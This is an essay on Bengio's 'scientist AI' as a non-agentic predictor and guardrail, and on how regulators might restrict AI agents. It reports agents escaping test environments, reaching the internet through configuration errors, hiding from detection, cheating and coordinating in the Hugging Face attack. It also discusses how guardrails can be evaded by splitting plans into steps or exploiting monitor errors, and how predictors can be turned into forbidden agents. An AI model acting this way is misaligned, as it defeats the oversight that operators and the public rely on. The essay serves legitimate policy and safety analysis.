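Sandberg, who argues for safer technology, thinks that speeding up desirable technologies may win political support more easily than slowing down or banning others, because people get excited about new research funding but resist limits. If so, scientist AI would be easier to support than a restriction, but politicians could also fund it and leave out the restriction.

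In his November essay, Amodei opposes a stop partly because he believes people can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He is defending Anthropic's approach to safety rather than scientist AI, but confidence in a different safe method could also give people a reason to oppose a stop, whether or not that confidence was justified.

How much governments lose by waiting for the alternative depends on how likely it is to succeed. Suppose that dangerous agents will arrive in five years and that governments have a 10 per cent chance of adopting a restriction in each year before then, which gives them a 41 per cent chance overall. Suppose also that LawZero promises a scientist AI in two years and that, if LawZero delivers it, the yearly chance then doubles to 20 per cent. The table compares governments that keep working on rules throughout with governments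 that do nothing for the first two years.

| What governments do | Chance of a restriction if scientist AI succeeds | Chance if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working on rules | 59% | 41% |
| Wait two years | 49% | 27% |

Waiting is worse in both cases. If the promise of scientist AI causes governments to wait, the project must have more than about a 64 per cent chance of success to make a restriction more likely than if nobody had proposed it. Critics mentioned in Wiblin's introduction to the interview doubt that scientist AI will be ready in time, because the most advanced models are improving fast and are very expensive to match.

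Bengio wants international agreements alongside the research, not after it. But companies and politicians could still use the prospect of a safe alternative as a reason to delay restrictions.

Legislators can reduce the danger by passing a restriction first and exempting non-agentic systems that meet stated conditions. Developers of scientist AI would then know what they could lawfully build, and the restriction would apply whether or not they succeeded. To write such an exemption, legislators would need a test to distinguish predictors from agents.

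## What scientist AI can do when enforcement is partial

Most laws work only partly. Speed limits slow many drivers and miss others, and a restriction on agents would probably stop some dangerous projects and miss the rest. The dilemma leaves out this possibility because it assumes that a restriction either works or fails. If enforcement is partial, the value of scientist AI depends on who runs the projects that get through.

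Partial enforcement divides developers and users into three groups. Compliers build no restricted agents and can use a predictor for research, as described earlier. Operators of permitted agents usually have to meet conditions. Evaders build restricted agents anyway.

People who comply by running no agents don't need a guardrail, and people who evade the restrictions can leave it out, so its main users would be the operators of permitted agents. Similarly, a speed limiter on a lorry does not slow a thief who has disconnected it, but limiters prevent some of the accidents that licensed lorries would otherwise cause.

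A critic could object that the main danger comes from people who evade the restrictions, and that a safeguard used only by people who already obey the law would not stop them. This objection is weaker the more of the risk comes from agents that the law permits.

### The restraints in force in late 2026

No government had banned advanced agents by December 2026, but several weaker restraints were in place. The European Union's were the strongest because they were legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the EU's AI Office gained the power on 2 August to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

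Developers of very capable models must have them tested by outside experts, monitor them after release and report serious incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in early November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, said formal investigations could follow.

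The Act may not cover agents that a company is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will apply the rules to a model in testing only after it escapes and affects the EU market. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. If they are right, an agent could escape from a laboratory and do damage in Europe without the Act applying.

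In the United States, the White House accord of September is voluntary, so a company could break its promise without breaking the law. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the accord as mainly self-regulation.

The United States and China have so far agreed mostly to talk. Their September statements set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before the presidents met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to share good practice in testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi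 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Of these steps, that agreement comes closest to limiting AI's autonomy, but it covers only military decisions.

The laboratories have also stopped work themselves. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI paused again in September after another research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. By then OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. These pauses halted risky work, but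 OpenAI alone decided when they began and ended.

States may also develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to do so within a year and to include independent oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems, and would not be a treaty or a regulation (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

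Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to the plan. Other governments are keener; Gill said 32 states and the European Commission had signed Norway and Finland's call to control frontier models.

None of these measures requires a developer to get permission before building or running an agent. They fall between the dilemma's two cases, but are much closer to no restriction than to effective restriction. They also apply almost entirely to companies that operate openly, whose agents caused the year's best-known incidents.

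### Permitted agents that exceeded their authority

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) summarized the incidents of the preceding months. Agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them. They had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated toward goals nobody had given them.

The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. ECO reports that more than 700 OpenAI agents took part while being tested. Anthropic reported similar events in its tests. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organizations.

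No law forbade these companies to build the agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Permitted agents are therefore part of the risk, and a restriction that stopped every secret project but let established laboratories continue would not have prevented the incidents.

We can't tell from the incidents how large that part is. Companies with a duty to report are more visible than people working in secret, and there was no ban on agents to evade. The known damage was also far from catastrophic. Bengio expects such behaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change how they train their most advanced models.

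Virkkunen said that companies, too, are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A company that doesn't know what its agents are doing cannot keep them within the law just by intending to, so it would benefit from a system that checks their actions.

A good guardrail could add more under a looser restriction, because there would be more permitted agents to check. If the law banned all unattended action, there would be no permitted agents and almost nothing for a guardrail to do. If it banned only agents above a very high level of capability, many of the agents behind the 2026 incidents might remain lawful.

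### How the guardrail would decide

Bengio and colleagues describe a three-step check. In an invented example, a company asks an agent to find out why its website is slow, under a safety rule that forbids interfering with other people's computers. The agent proposes sending 100,000 test requests to a supplier's server.

1. The guardrail interprets the rule. On a narrow reading, interfering means breaking in. On a broad reading, it also includes slowing the server down for other customers.
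2. It estimates the risk. It gives the action a 1 per cent chance of violating the narrow reading and a 20 per cent chance of violating the broad one. Anything that violates the narrow reading also violates the broad one, so the chance of violating at least one is 20 per cent.
3. It compares that figure with a threshold. If the threshold is 5 per cent, the guardrail blocks the action.

The guardrail is cautious because it counts a violation of any plausible reading of the rule. Suppose it estimated only a 10 per cent chance that the broad reading was the intended one. If it averaged the risk across the readings, weighted by how likely each is, the result would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 per cent, and it would allow the action. Under the approach that Bengio and colleagues propose, it would still block the action, provided that it counted the broad reading as plausible.

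A task can continue after the guardrail blocks an action. The guardrail could refer the decision to a person, or the operator could switch to a simpler AI system that stays within tighter limits.

The guardrail also has to reject some questions. If a question assumes something impossible, probability theory gives no single correct answer, and any number would satisfy the training objective. Very improbable assumptions cause similar trouble because small numerical errors can greatly change the answer. A capable agent with conflicting instructions might exploit this with a strained interpretation. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the guardrail reject questions whose assumptions fall below a small probability, especially if harm could result.

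They also want to use scientist AI before an agent is deployed. The system could evaluate the agent's behaviour during training, generate artificial situations to test it, and point out dangerous cases the developers had missed.

Regulators could start before a full scientist AI exists. Bengio and colleagues propose adapting existing language models in the short term to estimate risk and give short explanations. They admit that such models are not perfectly reliable. Because these models learned by imitating people, LawZero's argument about honesty does not apply to them, and a regulator who approved one would have to rely on testing.

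Companies already use monitors, so a scientist AI guardrail should be compared with those. When OpenAI set agents to attack its own research systems, the agents escaped from isolated environments and reached the live internet. But the company said in a statement quoted by The Tribune that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". If OpenAI's assessment of its own defences is accurate, ordinary monitoring already catches some of what a better guardrail would catch. Nobody has measured how much a scientist AI guardrail would add.

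### Where the guardrail could fail

Bengio said in an interview quoted by TRT World that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. In his recorded talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he adds that the monitor should not be an equally powerful agent, because such an agent might also be deceptive, like a dishonest prison guard. His solution relies on the fact that a monitor only has to predict what an action will cause, which does not require goals.

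On LawZero's present funding, the guardrail would probably fall behind new agents unless governments or large developers paid for it. Until it caught up, a regulator would have to either hold back the newest agents or accept a guardrail that those agents might be able to fool.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 per cent and an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with a risk just below that. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one action causes harm is about 63 per cent, even though the guardrail correctly approved each action. A regulator would need to limit the total risk of a task as well as the risk of each action.

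An agent might also split a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless. Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, so each question would have to include a record of what the agent had already done. When agents work together, as in the July attack, the record would have to cover all of them.

False alarms could become the most common practical complaint about guardrails. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are dangerous. A guardrail that catches 80 per cent of the dangerous actions stops eight. If it also mistakenly blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it causes about 10,000 needless interruptions a day. The company would be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking an action until the interruptions stopped.

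Bengio and colleagues do not claim that a guardrail would make a powerful agent completely safe, and they call for more research, especially on agents that hide their goals. They suspect that stronger guarantees would require limits on how developers design the agent itself. As a starting point, they suggest an agent built from scientist AI, with its own guardrails.

### Making the guardrail a condition of a licence

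Operators might not adopt a guardrail voluntarily if it slowed their agents down. At the 2025 talk, someone asked how to convince the leading laboratories not to develop agents. Bengio answered, "We're not going to be able to do that." He said the companies believe their survival is at stake, and that only regulation and governance could restrain them. He also thought developers should have to show that their systems are trustworthy.

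A licence could put this into practice. The law would forbid anyone to run an agent above some level of capability unless an approved guardrail checked its actions. To address the failures described above, the licence would need several terms:

- The regulator writes the safety rules and sets the thresholds, so that an operator cannot loosen them to avoid interruptions.
- Every route by which the agent can affect the outside world passes through the guardrail.
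- The licence covers training and internal testing as well as commercial use.
- An operator who upgrades the agent has to show again that the guardrail is capable enough.
- The operator keeps records of blocked actions and reports the serious ones.

The coverage of training and testing matters because several of the 2026 incidents happened before release, and how far EU law applies at that stage is disputed. The second term on the list would be the hardest to keep, because a guardrail cannot block an action that never reaches it, and agents got out in 2026 through configuration errors and software flaws. Ordinary computer security would therefore remain essential however good the predictor was.

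Before approving a guardrail, a regulator could test it on records of real incidents mixed with records of normal work. The regulator would give the guardrail each proposed action without the outcome, then count the harmful actions it missed and the harmless ones it blocked. The regulator could use records of the 2026 incidents if the companies handed them over. Agents more capable than any in the records might still behave differently.

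Countries that build no frontier models could use their purchasing power to make AI safer. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said her government should have an emergency switch for the AI systems it buys, as a condition of purchase. Berliner Zeitung reports that she also wanted a laboratory to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. A buyer could require a scientist AI guardrail in the same way. Liability for such damage would give operators another reason to use one, even in a country without licences.

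### How much risk would remain

The value of a guardrail depends on enforcement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five dangerous projects and that a restriction stops each independently with a probability of 0.9. The chance that it stops all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one gets through.

A project can get through because its developer hid it or because the regulator underestimated the danger and licensed it. Suppose that each of five projects has a 10 per cent chance of getting through, and that any project that gets through without a working guardrail causes a disaster. If half of the projects that get through use a guardrail, and it prevents disaster 80 per cent of the time, each project's chance of causing a disaster is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.06. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.94⁵, or 27 per cent, compared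 with 41 per cent without guardrails. It stays at 41 per cent if all the projects that get through are hidden ones whose developers refuse the guardrail.

In general, let n be the number of projects, s the chance of stopping each one, u the share of the remaining projects that use a guardrail, and g the chance that the guardrail works. Then:

P(at least one disaster) = 1 − [1 − (1 − s)(1 − ug)]ⁿ

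The table keeps the other numbers the same and changes only the chance of stopping each project.

| Chance of stopping each project | Chance of disaster without a guardrail | Chance if half use one | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no enforcement) | 100% | 99% | 1 |
| 50% | 97% | 83% | 14 |
| 80% | 67% | 47% | 20 |
| 90% | 41% | 27% | 14 |
| 99% | 5% | 3% | 2 |

With no enforcement, the critic is nearly right that scientist AI is useless, at least as a guardrail. So many projects go ahead that one will almost certainly cause a disaster, and the guardrail lowers the risk by only one percentage point. Even that estimate is optimistic, because half of the developers would be unlikely to use a guardrail that nobody required. With nearly perfect enforcement, little risk is left to reduce. The guardrail helps most in between, lowering the risk by just over 20 percentage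 points when the restriction stops about three in four projects.

The calculation assumes that the projects are independent, meaning that stopping one doesn't change the chance of stopping the others. But they might all get through together, for instance if a treaty collapsed. If there is a 90 per cent chance of stopping all five and a 10 per cent chance of stopping none, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent without a guardrail and 9.9 per cent with one. The guardrail is therefore useful when a restriction misses an occasional project, but nearly useless if restrictions usually fail by collapsing completely.

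Guardrails could also fail together if every operator used the same one and it had a hidden flaw. In the main example, this would lower the chance of at least one disaster only slightly, from 27 to 26 per cent, but it would make several disasters at once more likely.

The table is also based on the assumption that one disaster is as bad as five. That is reasonable for a permanent loss of human control, which could happen only once, but wrong for harms such as computer break-ins, where five are worse than three. The guardrail in the example would cut the expected number of harmful projects by 40 per cent at every level of enforcement. With no enforcement, the number would fall from five to three. The claim that scientist AI is useless without a restriction therefore holds only for catastrophes that a single project can cause.

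Stronger enforcement that raised the chance of stopping each project from 90 to 94 per cent would reduce the risk to 27 per cent, just as the guardrail does. If that were cheaper, a government with limited money should hire inspectors first. It might use scientist AI to help them by estimating which data centres were most likely to be hiding a forbidden project. This would not depend on evaders cooperating, though nobody has tested whether a predictor would be good at it.

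A badly designed licence could also reduce the benefit. If the guardrail were so slow or costly that some operators preferred to run their agents secretly, the share of missed projects that used it might fall from a half to a quarter. The chance of disaster would then be 34 per cent instead of 27.

### Defence against the projects that get through

Unless enforcement is perfect, people who evade the restrictions and refuse to use a guardrail remain a danger. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, so they think people may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend against a rogue one. They say a rogue agent might arise despite treaties if hostile actors turned a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, or if someone exploited an uncontrolled superintelligence as a geopolitical threat.

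Scientist AI's designers concede that people may one day need an agent, which weakens the case for scientist AI as a complete alternative to agents. The concession also weakens the dilemma. Critics are right that scientist AI cannot stop evaders, but they still have to explain what would. If a restriction will eventually miss something, somebody has to learn how to build a safe defender before an evader succeeds, and that research is one of the proposed uses of scientist AI.

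A defensive agent would need an exception from the restriction, and its operator would be the most important permit holder. It would also be the hardest agent for a scientist AI to guard, because the guardrail would have to be as capable as an agent designed to defeat all others. Governments would also have to agree on who could run the defensive agent. A rival might see a national project as a violation of the restriction, and the current dialogue between the United States and China is far from such an agreement.

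An agent built in one country could attack computer systems in any other, but some defence against such attacks doesn't require an agent. A predictor could estimate where a country's systems were most likely to have flaws, and people could check and repair them before an attack. This might help most where experts are scarce. Gill cited the *World Development Report 2026*, which found that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

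Prediction is less useful once an attack is under way. If an agent can take over a network in seconds, a defender who has to read a list of probabilities and choose a response will be too late. A simple automatic system could disconnect the network, but it might not be enough against an opponent that changed its methods, so the argument for a defensive agent is strongest in such attacks.

Publishing scientist AI so that every country could use it for defence would also give it to anyone evading the restrictions. Bengio and colleagues expect that hostile actors might turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, so the value of sharing it depends on how hard that conversion would be.

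## Whether a predictor can be turned into a forbidden agent

A user could turn scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to reach some goal, following its answer, reporting what happened and asking again. Bengio and colleagues, who proposed scientist AI, warn in their 2025 paper that someone could do this deliberately, perhaps for military or economic purposes, or by accident. Critics can therefore go further than calling scientist AI redundant and argue that it might make a restriction easier to break, because everyone who kept the rules would legally have most of what they needed to build a forbidden agent.

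Suppose the goal is to get a failed website working again. A small program lists twenty possible actions and asks the predictor how likely each one is to succeed. It carries out the most promising action, includes the result in its next questions and repeats. A task of fifty steps takes 1,000 questions, which a program could ask in minutes. The predictor never changes and keeps no memory of the questions. It supplies only intelligence, but the program records what has happened and supplies the goal and the ability to act, so the combination has all three pillars of agency.

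Developers already build agents in much this way. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes today's agents as a fixed language model connected to a computer by software called a harness. LawZero's design has similar parts. According to *AI Safety* (2026), an external program receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, while the predictor estimates their consequences. LawZero adds a check that blocks risky actions, which someone evading the restrictions would leave out.

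Nobody has shown how capable a converted predictor would be. Developers use reinforcement learning to make current models work well inside a harness, and scientist AI would not have had this training. It might also waste time scoring actions that a trained agent would never consider. But someone evading the restrictions with enough computing power could use the predictor's scores to train a faster agent.

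Even if the predictor has no hidden goals, as LawZero argues, that would not make the converted system safe, because the evader openly gives it a goal. Experience with ordinary language models also suggests that a model may become less safe when it is turned into an agent. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) found that attacks which mostly failed against a model on its own became highly successful once the model was part of a scientific agent.

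### How long a breakout would take

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough material for one weapon. The equivalent for AI is how long a party would need to build a forbidden agent from what it lawfully holds.

In an invented example, two states have the same chips. The first has only narrow tools, such as a protein predictor, and would need twelve months to train a general model, write a harness and test the result. The second already has a capable general predictor and would need only three months, for the harness and the tests. Inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of noticing either project in any month, and other governments need two months to stop it after noticing it. Inspectors therefore have ten months to catch the first state, which gives them an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). They have only one month to catch the second, so their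 chance is 20 per cent.

The real difference could be larger, because training a frontier model occupies a large data centre for months, while a harness is ordinary software. The agent could run on the same chips that lawfully ran the predictor, so inspectors watching the data centre might see little change.

How much scientist AI adds to this risk depends on what else the law permits. If general chat models stay legal, a state could convert one of those into an agent, and having a predictor as well would hardly shorten the time it needs. The objection to scientist AI is strongest if the restriction is strict enough to ban chat models too, but that is also when researchers would gain most from scientist AI.

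Governments have already begun to fund scientist AI. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two countries committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero in September 2026, part of which will go toward dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. Europa Press' *LawZero recibe el compromiso de hasta 300 millones de dólares en financiación* (2026) gives the announcement's three expected uses: safeguards for current frontier models, faster science, and a better understanding of AI's risks. The money falls far short of the billions that Bengio expects a frontier-scale model to cost. But if LawZero built one, the country that hosted it would need little time to turn it into a forbidden agent, whatever its intentions, and rivals would have to decide whether to trust that country.

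### What the rules would have to cover

A restriction that covered only finished agents would therefore come too late. Governments would also have to restrict who may use a capable predictor, who may hold a copy of it, and what software they may connect to it.

LawZero accepts that scientist AI could be misused, and Fornasiere and colleagues write that access to it "will need to be restricted and regulated". They are optimistic that a public version could be safe if users could ask only factual questions and could not ask about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a certain drug. Another copy of scientist AI would filter out forbidden questions and any others likely to cause significant harm.

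The two constraints would not by themselves stop someone from turning a predictor into an agent. "If someone restarts this server, will the website work?" would pass both, because it is a factual question and isn't about what an agent would do. The harm filter would have to detect a dangerous project from a long series of such ordinary questions.

An operator who ran the predictor as an online service could try to detect evasion and slow it down. Because the predictor keeps no memory, an evader would have to include the task's history in each question, and the operator could look for this pattern. The operator could also limit each user's daily questions. With a limit of 200, the website task above would take five days instead of minutes, while a scientist who asked fifty questions a day would be unaffected.

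Both measures would also hinder some legitimate research. In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues propose, people also ask what to do next, do it and feed back the result, so a laboratory's questions could look much like an evader's. A drug company that wanted estimates for a million compounds would need an exemption from the limit. Neither measure would affect a state that had its own copy. Guarding the trained network as closely as a dangerous material, so that possible evaders couldn't get copies, would probably lengthen breakout time more than any filter on questions. But it would also prevent the open publication that would help poorer countries most.

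### Whether there is a clear line between predictors and agents

To permit predictors and forbid agents, legislators need a way to tell them apart. After Bengio and colleagues posted a summary of their 2025 paper, researchers on the Alignment Forum argued about whether such a way exists.

The paper contrasts a chess-playing AI, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which only learns to fit its data. One critic thought this distinction too sharp, because the program mentioned earlier is either a classifier or a chess player depending on how people use its ratings.

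Another participant replied that developers are more likely to get a dangerous agent if they reward a system for outcomes in the world, measure those outcomes over long periods, and give the system frequent feedback from its surroundings. A system trained for years to raise a company's share price would almost certainly become a powerful agent. Today's language models carry less of this risk because their training rewards results on shorter tasks that are less closely tied to the outside world. Scientist AI is meant to be among the systems with the least risk, whose training scores only their outputs and ignores what those outputs cause.

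The same participant explained why a predictor does not become an agent when a user follows its advice. If a user planned to do the opposite of whatever the system recommended, an agent pursuing a particular result would change its recommendation to get that result anyway. A predictor trained only on truth would still give the same answer.

LawZero's July 2026 paper gives a mathematical example of a similar idea. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and a predictor publishes a forecast of the chance that it will move up. The forecast influences the number so that, if the forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent, the actual chance equals it. A predictor with a hidden goal could therefore steer the number while making only accurate forecasts. To bring the number to 10, the predictor would forecast a 75 per cent chance of a move up whenever the number was below 10, and 25 per cent whenever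 it was above.

LawZero places a condition on training called consequence invariance. Its counterpart for the finished predictor requires the predictor to treat up and down as mirror images in this example. If it forecasts 75 per cent at −5, it must forecast 25 per cent at +5, so it cannot push the number towards 10 from both places. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still push the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. They also say that a predictor will almost certainly break this rule at the start of training, so they impose consequence invariance on the training process.

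The critic agreed that agency is a spectrum and that LawZero's measures push systems toward the safe, less agentic end, but doubted that people can easily choose to stay there. The critic argued that once a predictor's outputs regularly affect the world, somebody may accidentally build an agent around it. The defender did not dispute this main danger, and thought that a harness could in principle produce a dangerous agent as easily as long-term reinforcement learning does. The defender found merely asking a predictor for a plan much less worrying.

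Another person pointed out that a system trained without rewards for outcomes may need more computing power to become as useful as one trained with them, for example at curing cancer. The extra computing power might bring back some of the agency that the training had avoided. Experiments would be needed to tell whether the training prevents more agency than the extra computing power adds.

A user might ask a predictor what code to put into a robot and install the answer unchanged. The discussion ended without settling whether a system trained only on truth could, in this way, push the world towards some outcome even though nobody had given it a goal. If it could, keeping rewards for outcomes out of training would not be enough.

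For legislators, the difficulty is that each way of drawing the line misses something:

- A rule about the network itself would have to permit or forbid both uses of the chess program.
- A rule about training could forbid rewards for outcomes in the world, but it would still permit a predictor after somebody had put it in a harness. Regulators would also need access to training records, because Bengio and colleagues say that their condition is hard to certify from a system's behaviour.
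- A rule about use would cover the harness, but use can change gradually.

A predictor can become an agent through a series of small changes, none of which looks like building an agent. Suppose doctors at a hospital read a predictor's estimates and order tests themselves. The hospital then lets software order the highest-rated test once a doctor approves it. Later the doctor approves orders in batches, and eventually reviews only the unusual ones. By then the software is managing most patients' tests unattended. A workable law would probably need rules on both training and use, and a somewhat arbitrary limit, such as the number of actions a system may take before a person has to make a decision.

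### Bengio's plan to build an agent

Bengio now intends to turn the predictor into an agent himself, in a way he thinks is safe. In the interview Wiblin recorded on 16 April 2026, Bengio said he could have explained his proposal better, because he had focused so much on systems that are not agents. According to the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, his next step after the guardrail is to use the honest predictor as the basis of an agent with the same kind of guarantees.

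LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes between explicit and implicit agency. Explicit agency comes from a visible program that keeps a model acting until a task is finished. Implicit agency comes from unintended drives that a model picked up in training. LawZero designs scientist AI to avoid implicit agency, and says that agency itself is not exactly the problem.

The agent would choose actions by using the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Suppose a company wants to speed up a slow computer. Turning off its security software has a 95 per cent chance of working but only a 40 per cent chance of working safely. Restarting it has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 69 per cent chance of working safely. An agent that chose only for speed would turn off the security software, while Bengio's would restart the computer.

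An agent that chose actions by their combined probability of success and safety would still need a guardrail with a separate limit on risk. Without one, it would choose an action with a 98 per cent chance of safe success and a 2 per cent chance of disaster over a harmless one with a 90 per cent chance of success.

Wiblin reminded Bengio that critics had once objected to scientist AI because a predictor could too easily be turned into an agent. Bengio agreed that he would do much the same, but aimed to preserve the predictor's safety. His main concern was that a separately trained agent could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly approves one in 10,000 harmful actions, an agent that searches through 100,000 of them will find about ten that the guardrail approves. Bengio would use one neural network for both jobs and train it so that the agent does not exploit cases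 where the guardrail is uncertain. This works only if the developer controls both parts. He called a completely adversarial case "hopeless" because no guardrail is perfect.

Bengio says the agent's guarantees rest on the same kind of mathematics as the predictor's, but the published proof covers only the predictor. The July paper lists safety cases for agents built on the predictor as future work, and LawZero does not appear to have published one since. Such a case would probably need a new argument, because the existing proof relies on consequence invariance, which rules out rewarding an answer even for its predicted effects. Training an agent to choose actions that achieve goals seems to require that kind of reward. Bengio told Wiblin that he would modify the training, but without the details, nobody outside LawZero can check whether the guarantee would still hold.

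### How a safe agent would change the dilemma

If Bengio succeeds, governments could restrict only agents that lack such guarantees. Developers would then use scientist AI to comply, so the dilemma's claim that a working restriction makes scientist AI unnecessary would be false. Similarly, car manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to meet limits on exhaust.

Complying would also mean giving up much less. In the earlier example, where agents were worth 100 and lawful tools 40, the expected penalty had to be at least 50. If lawful agents were worth 90 and avoided the harm worth 10, no penalty would be needed. Unlike a purely civilian tool, lawful agents could also give a state some of the military power it would otherwise gain by cheating.

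Bengio makes a similar argument without the numbers. He told Wiblin that companies and governments take risks because they don't know how to be both competitive and safe, and that a demonstrably safe method would make regulation much easier. If the method cost little, some companies might adopt it voluntarily, so it could help even where a restriction failed. He would still want regulation, because some developers would choose the dangerous method anyway.

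The ban he and his co-authors proposed in 2024 would need an exception for these agents. Since tests cannot show that long-term planners are safe, regulators would have to rely on a mathematical argument, backed by inspection. Bengio and colleagues write that a search for dangerous predictors could disprove the claim that such predictors are rare, but could not prove it.

Building the agent also gives up scientist AI's distinctive feature, which was supposed to be offering many of AI's benefits without agency. That would have let governments adopt a fairly simple rule against advanced autonomous planners. Under a rule based on guarantees, lawful and forbidden agents might behave identically during an inspection, so inspectors would have to check how developers had trained each agent and whether its guardrail was still connected.

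Breakout time would also be shorter for a state that started with a lawful agent, because it might only have to remove the safeguards instead of writing and testing a harness for a predictor. Bengio acknowledges that someone could remove the safeguards or tell the AI to "fend for yourself", and that the result would be as dangerous as an accidental loss of control. Steve Byrnes gave the same reason in 2019 for preferring oracles to safe agents.

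Even an intact agent could serve a harmful purpose, because the guarantee does not constrain the people who operate it. Bengio now thinks that a small group using AI to seize lasting power is probably more likely than a loss of human control, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control. Such a group would benefit more from a reliable agent than from one that might turn against it. The group could also write the safety goal itself. For example, a government that wanted to track down its opponents could leave surveillance out of its definition of harm, and inspectors who examined only the agent's training would find nothing wrong.
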